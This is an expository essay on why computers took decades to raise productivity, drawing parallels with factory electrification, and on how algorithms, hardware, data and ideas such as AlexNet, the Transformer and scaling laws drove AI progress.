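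Some of the forecasters also had something to sell. Worthington soon left his job to become a consultant on the electronic future. When Negroponte wrote about satellite cuff links, he was on the board of Motorola, which put billions of dollars into Iridium, a network of satellites for telephones and pagers. The business collapsed within months of its launch in 1998.

Yet Haigh thinks such talk also helped computers spread. Worthington had warned firms against giving a competitor a five-year lead, and business journals and the heads of computer companies gave similar warnings. Hundreds of firms ordered computers before anyone could show that the machines saved money. Many first set up a committee to study whether to buy one. Its members spent months learning about computers and could expect to run the new department if the firm bought one, so they nearly always recommended buying. Yearly shipments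 of computers for administration rose from about $10 million to $250 million in the first four years.

Worthington's advice was poor for a single firm. A company that waited until 1960 could rent a 1401 for less than the cheapest 650 and hire people who had learned to program at someone else's expense. But if every company had waited, IBM would have had few customers to pay for better machines, and there would have been far fewer programmers to hire. Exaggerated promises persuaded some firms to pay for experiments that later benefited others.

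## Why computers took decades to raise productivity

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow reviewed *Manufacturing Matters*, a book which argued that computer-controlled machines had revolutionised manufacturing. In his review, *We'd Better Watch Out*, Solow (1987) complained that the book claimed this without showing any break in productivity growth. He wrote that everyone felt there had been a technological revolution, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox.

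Issues in Science and Technology reports that American output per hour grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973, but by only 1.2 per cent a year between 1979 and 1997. Output per hour would double in 21 years at the first rate and in 58 years at the second. By 1987 American companies had been buying computers for more than thirty years.

One explanation is that computers, though widely visible, were still a small part of the economy. Triplett lists this first among possible answers in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1999). Oliner and Sichel concluded in 1994 that there was no puzzle, "just unrealistic expectations". In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), they report that the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 per cent a year in the early 1990s, but hardware earned only 1.4 per cent of business income. Growth accounting multiplies these two figures, which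 means hardware added about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth.

Paul David looked for an answer in the history of electric power. In *Computer And Dynamo*, David (1989) compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. A better-known short article followed in 1990. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. David argued that motors brought large gains only after manufacturers had rebuilt their factories around them.

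### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes how this happened. In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The entire network turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the factory. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

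The first manufacturers to use electricity on a large scale replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, two motors in the basement drove 1,700 looms through the existing shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor did not change.

In the 1890s some manufacturers switched to group drive, dividing their machines into groups that each had a motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 workshops. A manager could now switch off one workshop while the others kept running, and could build a new wing at an angle that would have been very awkward with the old shafts. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so even a 25 per cent saving on fuel reduced total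 costs by less than one per cent.

The last step was unit drive, with a separate motor on every machine. This usually cost more to install than group drive, because a motor that drove a group had to supply only the group's average demand, whereas each separate motor had to be strong enough for its machine's hardest work. Together, the separate motors often needed five to seven times the capacity of the single motor they replaced.

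Manufacturers bought electric motors anyway because unit drive freed their machines from the shafts. They could arrange the machines in the order of the work, so workers no longer carried half-finished goods back and forth across the building. With no belts overhead, cranes could reach any part of the floor. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building. Manufacturers told engineering meetings around 1900 that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the old system.

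The new layouts worked best in new buildings. David and Wright explain that a single-storey factory suited a continuous flow of materials and could have lighter walls because it had no heavy shafts to support. An owner with a sound four-storey mill had little reason to knock it down. Machine tools needed redesigning because makers had built them to run from belts. Before about 1914, many factories also had no cheap electricity to buy. In 1909 manufacturers generated the power for 64 per cent of their motor capacity themselves, but in 1919 they bought the power for 57 per cent of it from utilities. Some utilities helped customers with the co-invention. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free.

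### The surge of the 1920s

Devine's figures for American manufacturing compare the spread of motors with output per hour worked and output per unit of capital, both set at 100 in 1879:

| Year | Motors' share of capacity for driving machines | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

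Output per hour grew by about 1.1 per cent a year from 1909 to 1919 and 5.6 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929, although the motors' share rose by similar amounts in both decades. David and Wright find the same jump in total factor productivity, which grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades and then by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s.

If motors had mattered only as a cheaper source of power, productivity should have risen about as much in the 1910s. The timing makes more sense if many of the earlier motors turned shafts and many of the later ones drove single machines. Devine thinks this happened, but nobody collected comprehensive figures on the types of drive in use, so he uses engineering debates, textbooks and the growth of the utilities to date the change.

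Mass immigration from Europe had also ended by the 1920s, and hourly wages in industry, adjusted for inflation, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to save labour, much as farmers did when wages rose and tractors became profitable. David and Wright accept that electricity alone can't explain the surge in productivity, and attribute it to separate developments in power and labour that came together.

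Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2015), in *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, give electricity a smaller role. David and Wright had found faster productivity growth in 13 of 14 groups of industries and took this as a sign of a common cause. Bakker and colleagues agree that the gains were widespread but think they had many unrelated causes. They estimate that electrical equipment, including its side effects on other parts of production, supplied only 28 per cent of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity in the 1920s.

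If that growth was about 5 per cent a year, 28 per cent of it is still 1.4 points a year, which is a lot for one technology. A forecast that computers will match the dynamo should start from that 1.4 points rather than from the whole surge, which is often credited to the dynamo.

### Which factories gained

National totals can't show whether the factories that reorganised were the ones that gained. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses reports from 1905 to 1926 on individual factories in North Carolina, including 714 cotton mills. Over that period, the share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent.

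Damron compared each mill's productivity before and after it electrified with changes at other mills over the same years, because electrified mills might have been more productive only because better managers ran them. Electrifying raised output per worker by 10 per cent and total factor productivity by 9 per cent. This suggests that enthusiasts overstated the gains when they reported 20 or 30 per cent around 1900, though cotton mills may have had less to gain than machine shops.

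Damron then looked for the source of the gain. The mills installed more spindles and horsepower per worker, but this explains little of the gain, because total factor productivity, which already accounts for these inputs, rose almost as much as output per worker. The mills did not become more likely to run a night shift, and they did not seem to make better cloth. Damron concludes that they must have gained by rearranging their machines. Mills that ran entirely on electricity also had a much larger advantage over unelectrified mills than partly electrified mills did.

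This is fairly good evidence for David's account, but it is indirect. Nobody reported the floor plans, so Damron infers reorganisation by ruling out some other explanations. The comparison between full and partial electrification doesn't follow the same mills over time, so better management could explain part of the difference.

The study also shows that some of the delay came from limited access to electricity and capital, rather than from having to learn how to use motors or lay out factories around them. Factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify than those more than 70 km away. Corporations were more likely to electrify than individual owners, mainly because they had more capital.

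Computers may have produced a similarly uneven pattern. *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* reports that studies of individual businesses typically found large benefits from information technology, even while national productivity figures were poor. In Bresnahan and Greenstein's survey, the banks and insurers had to redesign the most and were among the last to move off mainframes.

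### Making computers and using them

American productivity growth recovered in the late 1990s. Output per hour outside farming grew by nearly 2.7 per cent a year from 1996 to 1999, up from about 1.6 per cent a year in the first half of the decade. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the improvement to information technology.

Almost half a point came from using the technology, as businesses bought enough hardware, software and communication equipment to give each worker far more to work with. To estimate this equipment's contribution, Oliner and Sichel assumed that every kind of capital earns the same return after costs. A personal computer in 1997 lost about 30 per cent of its value a year through depreciation and another 34 per cent because new computers kept getting cheaper. To cover those losses and earn the normal 4 per cent return, it had to bring in 68 per cent of its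 value every year. Computers therefore get a larger weight in the estimate than buildings worth the same amount.

About another quarter of a point came from producing computers and the chips inside them more efficiently. Oliner and Sichel inferred this from prices, reasoning that if chip prices fall quickly while chipmakers' wages and material costs stay the same, chipmakers must be producing more with the same resources, or they would go out of business. By this measure, the makers of computers and their chips accounted for nearly two-fifths of the growth in business efficiency in the late 1990s, although they were a tiny part of the economy.

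Robert Gordon, an economist who was sceptical of the computer boom, credited the makers with everything. He estimated that computer manufacturers' output per hour had grown by 25.1 per cent a year before the end of 1995, when they produced 0.9 per cent of business output, and by 35.1 per cent afterwards, when they produced 1.5 per cent:

0.015 × 35.1 − 0.009 × 25.1 ≈ 0.3 points a year

In his 1999 paper, Robert Gordon adjusted productivity growth for the business cycle and for changes in how statisticians measured prices. He found that the improvement left in the long-run rate matched the contribution from computer makers, with none left over for computer users. Oliner and Sichel got nearly the same figure for the makers, so they and Gordon disagreed mainly about how much of the rest of the unadjusted improvement would last.

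Estimates of what users gained from hardware alone varied even more. For the late 1990s they ranged from 0.36 to more than 0.8 percentage points of growth a year, with Oliner and Sichel at about 0.6, but their Federal Reserve colleague Michael Kiley estimated a negative contribution. He assumed that installing computers disrupts a business, and firms were installing so many that the disruption outweighed the benefit. In his model, the contribution would reach about half a point a year only after the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel replied that computers need costly support and training long after a firm installs them, so these costs would not fall away as Kiley assumed.

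This range is a reason to be cautious about the method. Oliner and Sichel observed how much firms spent on computers and assumed that the spending was worthwhile. They did not observe whether computers made anyone more productive, so their estimate of computers' contribution would have been much the same even if many firms had wasted their money.

The surge after 1995 also differs from the one in the 1920s. Electrified factories in the 1920s got more output from the same labour and capital, as David's argument requires. In the 1990s, the largest identified part of the improvement came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest came from the small industry that made that equipment. David's argument therefore matches the timing of the later surge better than its causes.

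### The productivity J-curve

Kiley treated the effort of installing computers as a cost. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) treats much of that effort as investment that statisticians fail to record. When a company builds a warehouse, statisticians count it as output in the year it is finished and as capital afterwards. When a company spends a year retraining staff and redesigning procedures, it also creates something of lasting value, but official figures include only the wages, so the people doing this work seem to produce nothing.

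A simple example shows how this affects the figures. A company has 100 workers, who each make one unit of goods a year, and it uses no other inputs. In the second year it moves ten workers from production to designing a new way of working. The company loses ten units of output that year, but the design then adds two units every year, a fifth of the output lost.

| Year | Goods made | Uncounted investment | Measured productivity | True productivity |
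|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 102 | 0 | 102 | 100 |

Measured productivity fell by 10 per cent and then rose by 13 per cent, although the company was equally efficient throughout. In the second year it made 90 units of goods and ten units of investment, and in the third it earned a normal return on that investment. An economist who didn't know about the design would think the company had become less efficient and then improved sharply. A graph of measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

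Across an economy, some firms are investing while others are already benefiting. Official figures understate productivity growth while uncounted investment is rising quickly, and overstate it later, when that investment has levelled off but its returns are still growing.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found substantial effects of this kind for software in the United States, and smaller ones for hardware. They estimate that true total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017, so the gap widened by about 0.3 per cent a year. On these estimates, official figures still understated average growth between 2004 and 2017, long after offices had filled with computers, because firms kept investing in new software and the changes that went with it.

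Nobody records the investment in training and new procedures, so economists have to infer it, which makes this explanation hard to test. One method, which Brynjolfsson and Shinkyu Yang used in 1999, is to measure how much more investors pay for companies that own a lot of computers. If a dollar of computers goes with several dollars of extra market value, the difference may reflect that investment. It may also reflect good managers, market power or overexcited investors. The crash in technology shares in 2000 suggests that investors were overexcited.

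### An argument that is hard to refute

If computers raised the productivity of the people who used them, productivity should have grown faster in the industries that bought the most. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues tested this in *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), using data on American manufacturing industries that use information technology. They found some signs of faster productivity growth in the heaviest users, depending on the measure, but none after the late 1990s.

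Their other result is harder to reconcile with the idea that computers made industries more efficient. A more efficient industry can usually cut its prices and sell more, but in the industries that used computers most, output fell relative to the rest of manufacturing. Where output per worker rose, it was because employment had fallen even faster than output.

This study covers only manufacturing, but banks, shops and offices bought computers too. Foreign competition may also have hurt some of the heaviest users for reasons unrelated to computers. Still, manufacturers had been using computers for four decades by the late 1990s. David's account can explain why the gains came late, but not why they appeared briefly and then stopped.

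Almost any result is consistent with the claim that new technologies raise productivity only after a long delay. If productivity rises, supporters can say the delay has ended, and if it doesn't, they can say firms are still reorganising. Under the J-curve, even a fall in measured productivity can be a sign of investment. In its early years, a technology that will never raise productivity looks much the same as one that will do so after forty years. The comparison with electricity is also selective, since historians chose it knowing that electricity had succeeded.

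David and Wright thought that computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far through the American economy as electricity had through manufacturing in 1900, so it was too early to be disappointed by their effect on productivity. But they warned that computers would not necessarily spread the way electricity had, or bring a surge in productivity.

The argument can be tested if it predicts who should gain and when. David's version implies that reorganised firms will outperform firms that buy the same equipment and change nothing, and Damron's evidence from mills broadly supports this. If the J-curve explanation is right, its supporters should be able to find employees redesigning work while measured productivity is low. Without such evidence, a delay only justifies further research.

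### Does diffusion decide which countries lead?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding extends the argument about slow diffusion from firms to the rivalry between great powers. He argues that the advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its ordinary industries, whereas many scholars had held that a country rises by dominating new, fast-growing industries and taking most of the profits before others catch up. Spreading a technology this widely takes decades, and in Ding's view it depends more on training large numbers of engineers who can adapt it to local needs than on having a few brilliant inventors.

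One of Ding's main cases is the competition between the United States and Japan in computing. Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s, and by the end of the decade they sold about half of the world's semiconductors. Many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power, but in the 1990s it fell back relative to the United States. If control of new industries were decisive, Japan should have kept gaining. Ding argues that the United States pulled ahead because its businesses used computers across a wider range of industries, helped by universities that had set up computer science departments early and trained many more software engineers.

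Japan's case is stronger evidence against the rival theory than for Ding's own. Japan's success in chips and electronics clearly did not make it the leading power. But Japanese share and property prices also collapsed at the start of the 1990s, and years of bad bank loans followed. That could have held the country back even if every Japanese office had used computers as well as the best American offices did.

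The timing is also a problem for Ding's argument, because Japan's challenge had already faltered before American productivity growth picked up in 1996. And a good part of the American recovery came from making computers and chips, where American firms had regained much of their lost market share. Someone who thinks leading industries decide which country gets ahead could reply that Japan had won the market for memory chips, while the United States kept the more valuable ones for processors and software. If Gordon was right that computer and chip makers accounted for the whole improvement, the American recovery supports that reply better than it supports Ding's argument.

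According to David and Wright, British manufacturing was about as electrified as American manufacturing by the end of the 1930s, because Britain could copy a finished technology and build its national grid quickly. Britain's total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937, three times the rate before 1914 but far below the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to American high schools, which supplied workers who could learn new routines quickly, and to American managers' long experience of paying high wages. That fits Ding's emphasis on skills, but it also means two countries can use a technology equally widely and gain very different amounts from it.

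## Better algorithms and faster machines, 1950 to 2019

While users were working out how to use computers, engineers were making the machines faster and computer scientists were finding faster algorithms (step-by-step procedures for solving problems). In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president reported that in many areas better algorithms had helped far more than faster processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that the council relied on a single example. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to study 113 problems that textbooks treat as important.

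### Algorithms against hardware

Sherry and Thompson studied how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the size of the problem. A simple way to sort n names compares nearly every pair, which takes about n² steps. Merge sort takes about n × log₂ n steps, which makes it about 100 times faster for a thousand names, about 50,000 times faster for a million, and about 33 million times faster for a billion. The gain grows with scale, as it does for scale-dependent improvements in AI.

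The comparison with hardware therefore depends on the size of the problem:

| Size of problem | Share of problems where algorithms improved faster than hardware | Median yearly gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

For just under half of the problems, algorithms improved little or not at all at any problem size. For 14 per cent, they improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average. In most of these cases the first algorithm took exponential time. If n is 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years to run a method that needs 2ⁿ steps. It would run a method that needs n³ steps in a thousandth of a second, a difference that no improvement in hardware could have made up.

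One reason so many problems saw no progress is that their algorithms can't get much better. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, cite research finding that about half of such problems already have an algorithm whose number of steps grows as slowly as possible with the size of the problem. They also studied the effect of accepting an approximate answer, which Sherry and Thompson had left out. This brought large gains for only about a fifth of 118 problems, but some were enormous. Finding the shortest route through 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, while an approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most one and a half times the shortest.

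Counting steps ignores some practical overhead. Certain fast methods for multiplying matrices, for example, have so much fixed overhead that nobody uses them. Sherry and Thompson checked for this in 65 per cent of their problems and found that it made little difference overall. A bigger problem is that algorithms look best on problems with a billion items, which people could tackle only once computers had enough memory, so hardware deserves some of the credit for those gains.

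A more direct test is to run old software on new machines. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test for linear programming, which finds the best values for a set of quantities within fixed limits, such as the amount of each ingredient in the cheapest animal feed that contains enough protein. It also covers mixed-integer programming, in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of flights an airline schedules. Over about 20 years, hardware made both about 20 times faster. Better algorithms made linear programming another 9 times faster and mixed-integer programming another 50 times faster, for total speedups of about 180 and 1,000 times.

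The factor of 50 may be too high, because the new solvers could use eight processor cores at once and the old ones mostly used one. Companies had also tuned the new solvers to the test problems, and one of the four authors worked for a company that sells a solver. But the factor covers only problems that the old solvers could finish within a day. In the main collection, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 problems, even on a modern computer, and the new solvers typically solved those in under two minutes. Koch and colleagues left these failures out of the average because including them could have produced any speed-up from 37 to 8,125, depending on the time limit and the penalty for failing.

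Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran a similar test on programs that decide whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true together. They gave each program 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The best program of each generation solved this many:

| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best program from 1996–2003 | 73 | 93 |
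| Best program from 2016–2019 | 106 | 195 |

New software on the old computer slightly outperformed old software on the new computer. The new computer let the old programs solve 20 more problems and the new programs 89 more. Together, the new software and computer solved 122 more problems than the old ones. Of these, 53 can be credited to hardware or software alone, and the other 69 needed both. The test probably understates the value of hardware, because the researchers rejected a collection with many problems too large for the 1999 machine.

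*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that in fields other than language modeling, better algorithms have often been worth a doubling of compute every one to two years, which is close to the historical pace of hardware. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests one explanation, which is that people always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but need faster machines to find out which ones work. Neural networks fit this explanation well.

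### The parts of AlexNet

AlexNet is a neural network that won a contest in recognising photographs in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes training it on 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. The contest allowed five guesses for each image, and the winning entry missed the right category with all five 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. That entry averaged seven networks, two of which had trained on extra images, but a single network would also have won, with an error rate of 18.2 per cent.

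Most of its parts were much older:

| Part | What it does | Origin | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Applies the same small filter all over an image | Kunihiko Fukushima, about 1980 | A good training method, until Yann LeCun and colleagues added backpropagation in 1989 |
| Backpropagation | Works backwards from the error to find how each parameter affects it | 1960s and 1970s, popular from 1986 | Compute and labelled data |
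| Rectified linear units | Replace negative values with zero | 1969, common in deep networks from about 2010 | Evidence that they speed up training |
| Graphics processing units (GPUs) | Do many simple calculations at once | Video games; neural networks from about 2004 | Software to train large networks on them |
| ImageNet | Supplies labelled photographs | 2009 | Online photographs and people to label them |
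| Dropout | Switches off random parts of the network during training | 2012 | The idea itself |

The newer ideas made a large network practical. Earlier networks passed values through a curve that flattens out at both ends, where a change in a parameter hardly affects the error and training slows down. Rectified linear units don't flatten out for positive values. In one test, a small network that used them reached the same training error six times faster than one that used the older curve. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, enough to memorise many of its training images without learning anything that would help with new ones. Dropout reduced this problem by switching off a random half of the units in two layers at each step, so no unit could rely on particular others. Randomly cropping and mirroring the images also helped reduce it.

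In a prologue and epilogue added in 2017, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and computation, and call ImageNet the essential missing ingredient. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, blames the delay more on hardware. Ordinary processors were slow at multiplying matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later other researchers did the same with two cores and four GPUs.

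Neither explanation is enough alone. Most earlier collections held tens of thousands of labelled images, and AlexNet was prone to memorising even 1.2 million. But without GPUs, training on so many images would have taken far longer than the five or six days it took. AlexNet is mainly an example of old ideas that finally had enough compute and data, though a few recent ideas made it possible to use both.

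### From the LSTM to the Transformer

Text has an order, so researchers long used recurrent networks, which process one word at a time and carry a set of numbers forward as a memory. These networks had trouble learning connections between distant words because, during training, the effect of an early word on a later error passes back through every step in between. If each step multiplies that effect by 0.9, about 0.003 per cent of it is left after 100 steps.

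In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which carries its memory forward mainly by addition. In its later standard form, the update is:

new memory = f × old memory + i × new information

An LSTM network uses the current word and its own previous output to calculate f, the fraction of the old memory it keeps, and i, the fraction of new information it adds. Both are between 0 and 1. If f stays at 0.999, about 90 per cent of the old memory remains after 100 steps. In the original version f was always 1, and Felix Gers and colleagues made it adjustable around 2000. There was too little computing power and data for the LSTM at the time, and it became standard in speech recognition and translation only in the 2010s.

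Translation programs of this kind had another weakness. One network compressed the whole sentence into a fixed number of values, and a second network produced the translation from them. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this was a bottleneck for long sentences. They gave the second network access to the original sentence and had it assign a weight to every original word for each word it produced. This mechanism, called attention, brought their program level with the best existing system for translating English into French.

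Attention was still an addition to a recurrent network. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and called the result the Transformer. It calculates three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. The match between one word's query and another's key determines how much of the second word's value goes into the new description of the first:

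attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of each key. Softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, if a word's match scores with three words are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

An LSTM training on a 1,000-word passage has to take 1,000 steps one after another. A Transformer compares all one million pairs of words at once in each layer. This can require more arithmetic on a long passage, but GPUs do this arithmetic quickly. The Transformer scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, more than 2 points above the previous best, and took much less time to train.

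Some other parts of the Transformer were also recent, including shortcuts between layers (2015) and a way of keeping the values in each layer in a stable range (2016). By 2016 researchers had also used attention to relate words within a single text. GPUs and large collections of translated text already existed, so the main thing missing was the idea that a model could use attention without recurrence. The Transformer is therefore a better example than AlexNet of progress through new ideas, although its main advantage was better use of the hardware.

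### Was deep learning a scientific revolution?

In *Revolution in Science* (1985), the historian I. B. Cohen proposed four tests for a scientific revolution: whether people thought at the time that a revolution was happening, whether later writings in the field show a clear change, whether historians consider it a revolution, and whether scientists now working in the field do.

Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, passes at least two of the tests in computer vision. Most of the field changed its methods within a year or two, including people who had been sceptical. That is better evidence than the words "revolution" and "paradigm shift" used by Krizhevsky and colleagues, who were hardly neutral. The literature also changed, as researchers mostly stopped designing programs to find edges and other features chosen by hand and let the network learn its own features instead.

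Scientists today also view deep networks favourably. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on them. Hinton told Communications of the ACM that people had once thought he was "completely crazy" to work on them. Historians have had much less time to judge the work, so their verdict remains open.

Cohen's tests depend on how people received a change, whereas Thomas Kuhn tried to explain how such changes happen. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes a paradigm as an achievement that a field takes as its model, along with its problems and standards. Scientists mostly solve puzzles within the paradigm until failures build up and a rival replaces it.

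This story partly fits deep learning. A leading computer vision conference once rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. By the new standard, the network only had to work. But Kuhn thought supporters of rival paradigms often couldn't agree on how to compare them, and here both sides accepted the error rate on the same photographs as the measure. The winning ideas also came from the 1980s, and much of what had changed since then was the equipment. A field can therefore pass Cohen's tests without a major new idea.

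### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws a general conclusion from cases like these. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, argues in four steps:

1. AI researchers often build their own knowledge of a task into a program.
2. This helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
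4. The breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that uses more computation, through search or learning.

The argument rests on the observation that computation keeps getting cheaper. A method that looks wasteful when a project begins may be affordable a few years later, but researchers plan as if their computers will stay the same.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of moves. Programs took about 20 years longer to succeed at Go, where learning from games they played against themselves was also important. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

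Sutton doesn't count cases in which researchers spent heavily on a general method and got nowhere, so his examples can't show how often such methods work. The examples also involve more ideas than they first seem to. The kind of search that won at chess was not enough for Go, which has far more possible moves, even with faster computers. I take Sutton's lesson as advice to look for ideas that keep improving with more compute. It is weak evidence that ideas don't matter.

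The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week, arguing in *A Better Lesson* that people still put their knowledge into these systems, only in different places. People designed convolution so that a network would recognise an object anywhere in an image, labelled the training images, and chose the network's structure. Brooks also objects that the approach needs far more examples than a person does, that only very large companies can afford it, and that chips are no longer improving as fast. He wants to count everything a system requires, including human ingenuity and energy.

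Later developments favour Sutton on the first point. In 2020 Google researchers applied a Transformer to images. It had much less built-in structure than a convolutional network, and did worse than one when trained on about a million images but better when trained on hundreds of millions. Built-in knowledge substituted for data and became less useful as data grew, much as Sutton would predict. Language models also reduced the need for labels, because pretraining uses ordinary text.

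Brooks was right about the cost of leading systems, but he was too pessimistic about the supply of compute. Companies bought many more chips, so training runs kept growing even as individual chips improved more slowly. This also weakens Sutton's explanation, because cheaper compute was only part of the reason more became available.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker's essay uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he couldn't get parts made precisely enough. Others rediscovered many of his ideas a century later.

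Hooker thinks a lack of suitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. The specialised AI machines of the 1980s and the field's two most popular programming languages were mostly used for programs that followed logical rules. Companies that tried to make chips for neural networks had too few customers to cover the cost. GPUs solved the problem by accident, because people who bought them for video games had already paid for their development.

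If Hooker is right, relying on more computation also means favoring the kind of computation that current chips do well. For example, Koch and colleagues report that none of the leading mixed-integer solvers used GPUs in 2020, because GPUs work best on full tables of numbers and the solvers' tables are mostly zeros. Hooker's own example is the capsule network, a design meant to handle rotated objects better, which runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. She expects such problems to get worse as companies build chips specifically for today's neural networks. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so few companies will build one for an unproven idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives the same warning about chips designed around the Transformer.

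It is hard to prove that an idea lost for this reason, as Hooker acknowledges. Nobody knows, for example, whether capsule networks would have beaten their rivals on suitable chips. The Transformer's success was also not entirely luck, since Vaswani and colleagues presented its suitability for parallel computation as one of its merits. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence which chips companies build, for instance by developing methods that create a market for them. There is much stronger evidence that hardware delayed neural networks than that it is now holding back something better.

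### Kai-Fu Lee's forecast

In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee argued that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. In his view, deep learning was the breakthrough, and most of the remaining work was applying it to business, medicine, transport and other fields. Lee thought this would favour China, which had plenty of data, engineers and determined entrepreneurs. Like Jeffrey Ding later, he expected application to matter more than invention in deciding which country gained most, but he expected it to happen much faster than Ding did.

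Lee was right that existing methods had many uses left. Companies put image and speech recognition into a wide range of products, often without fundamentally changing the methods. In a way, he was also right about the next systems, because their basic design already existed. Vaswani's team had published the Transformer the year before his book came out. Much of the progress that followed came from training larger Transformers on more text.

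Lee expected the main gains to come from applying pattern recognition to one task after another. Instead, researchers built language models that could write, translate and program with the same network, and in 2022 one of them, ChatGPT, became a popular product. Making such models useful also took new post-training methods, which few people would have expected from Lee's division into discovery and implementation. Companies kept spending heavily on research, and from 2024 some prominent researchers argued that the field again needed new ideas more than scale. Lee's forecast that discovery was largely over was wrong, but his view holds up better as a claim that one discovery can support many years of further work.

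## How much of AI's progress since 2012 came from ideas

Testing a claim like Lee's, that discovery had given way to implementation, requires measuring both. For AI models, researchers have mostly estimated how much compute better methods save. Their estimates range from 9 per cent a year to 60-fold a year, largely because the researchers measured different things.

### Scaling laws

When developers train larger networks on more text, the loss falls along a smooth curve. Researchers fit such curves to the results of many training runs and call them scaling laws. The simplest form is

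loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. The rest of the loss shrinks by the same percentage with each tenfold increase in compute.

The exponent α is small, so reducing the error by scaling takes a lot of compute. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. With the exponent of about 0.15 that DeepMind researchers found in 2022, that is roughly 90 times as much.

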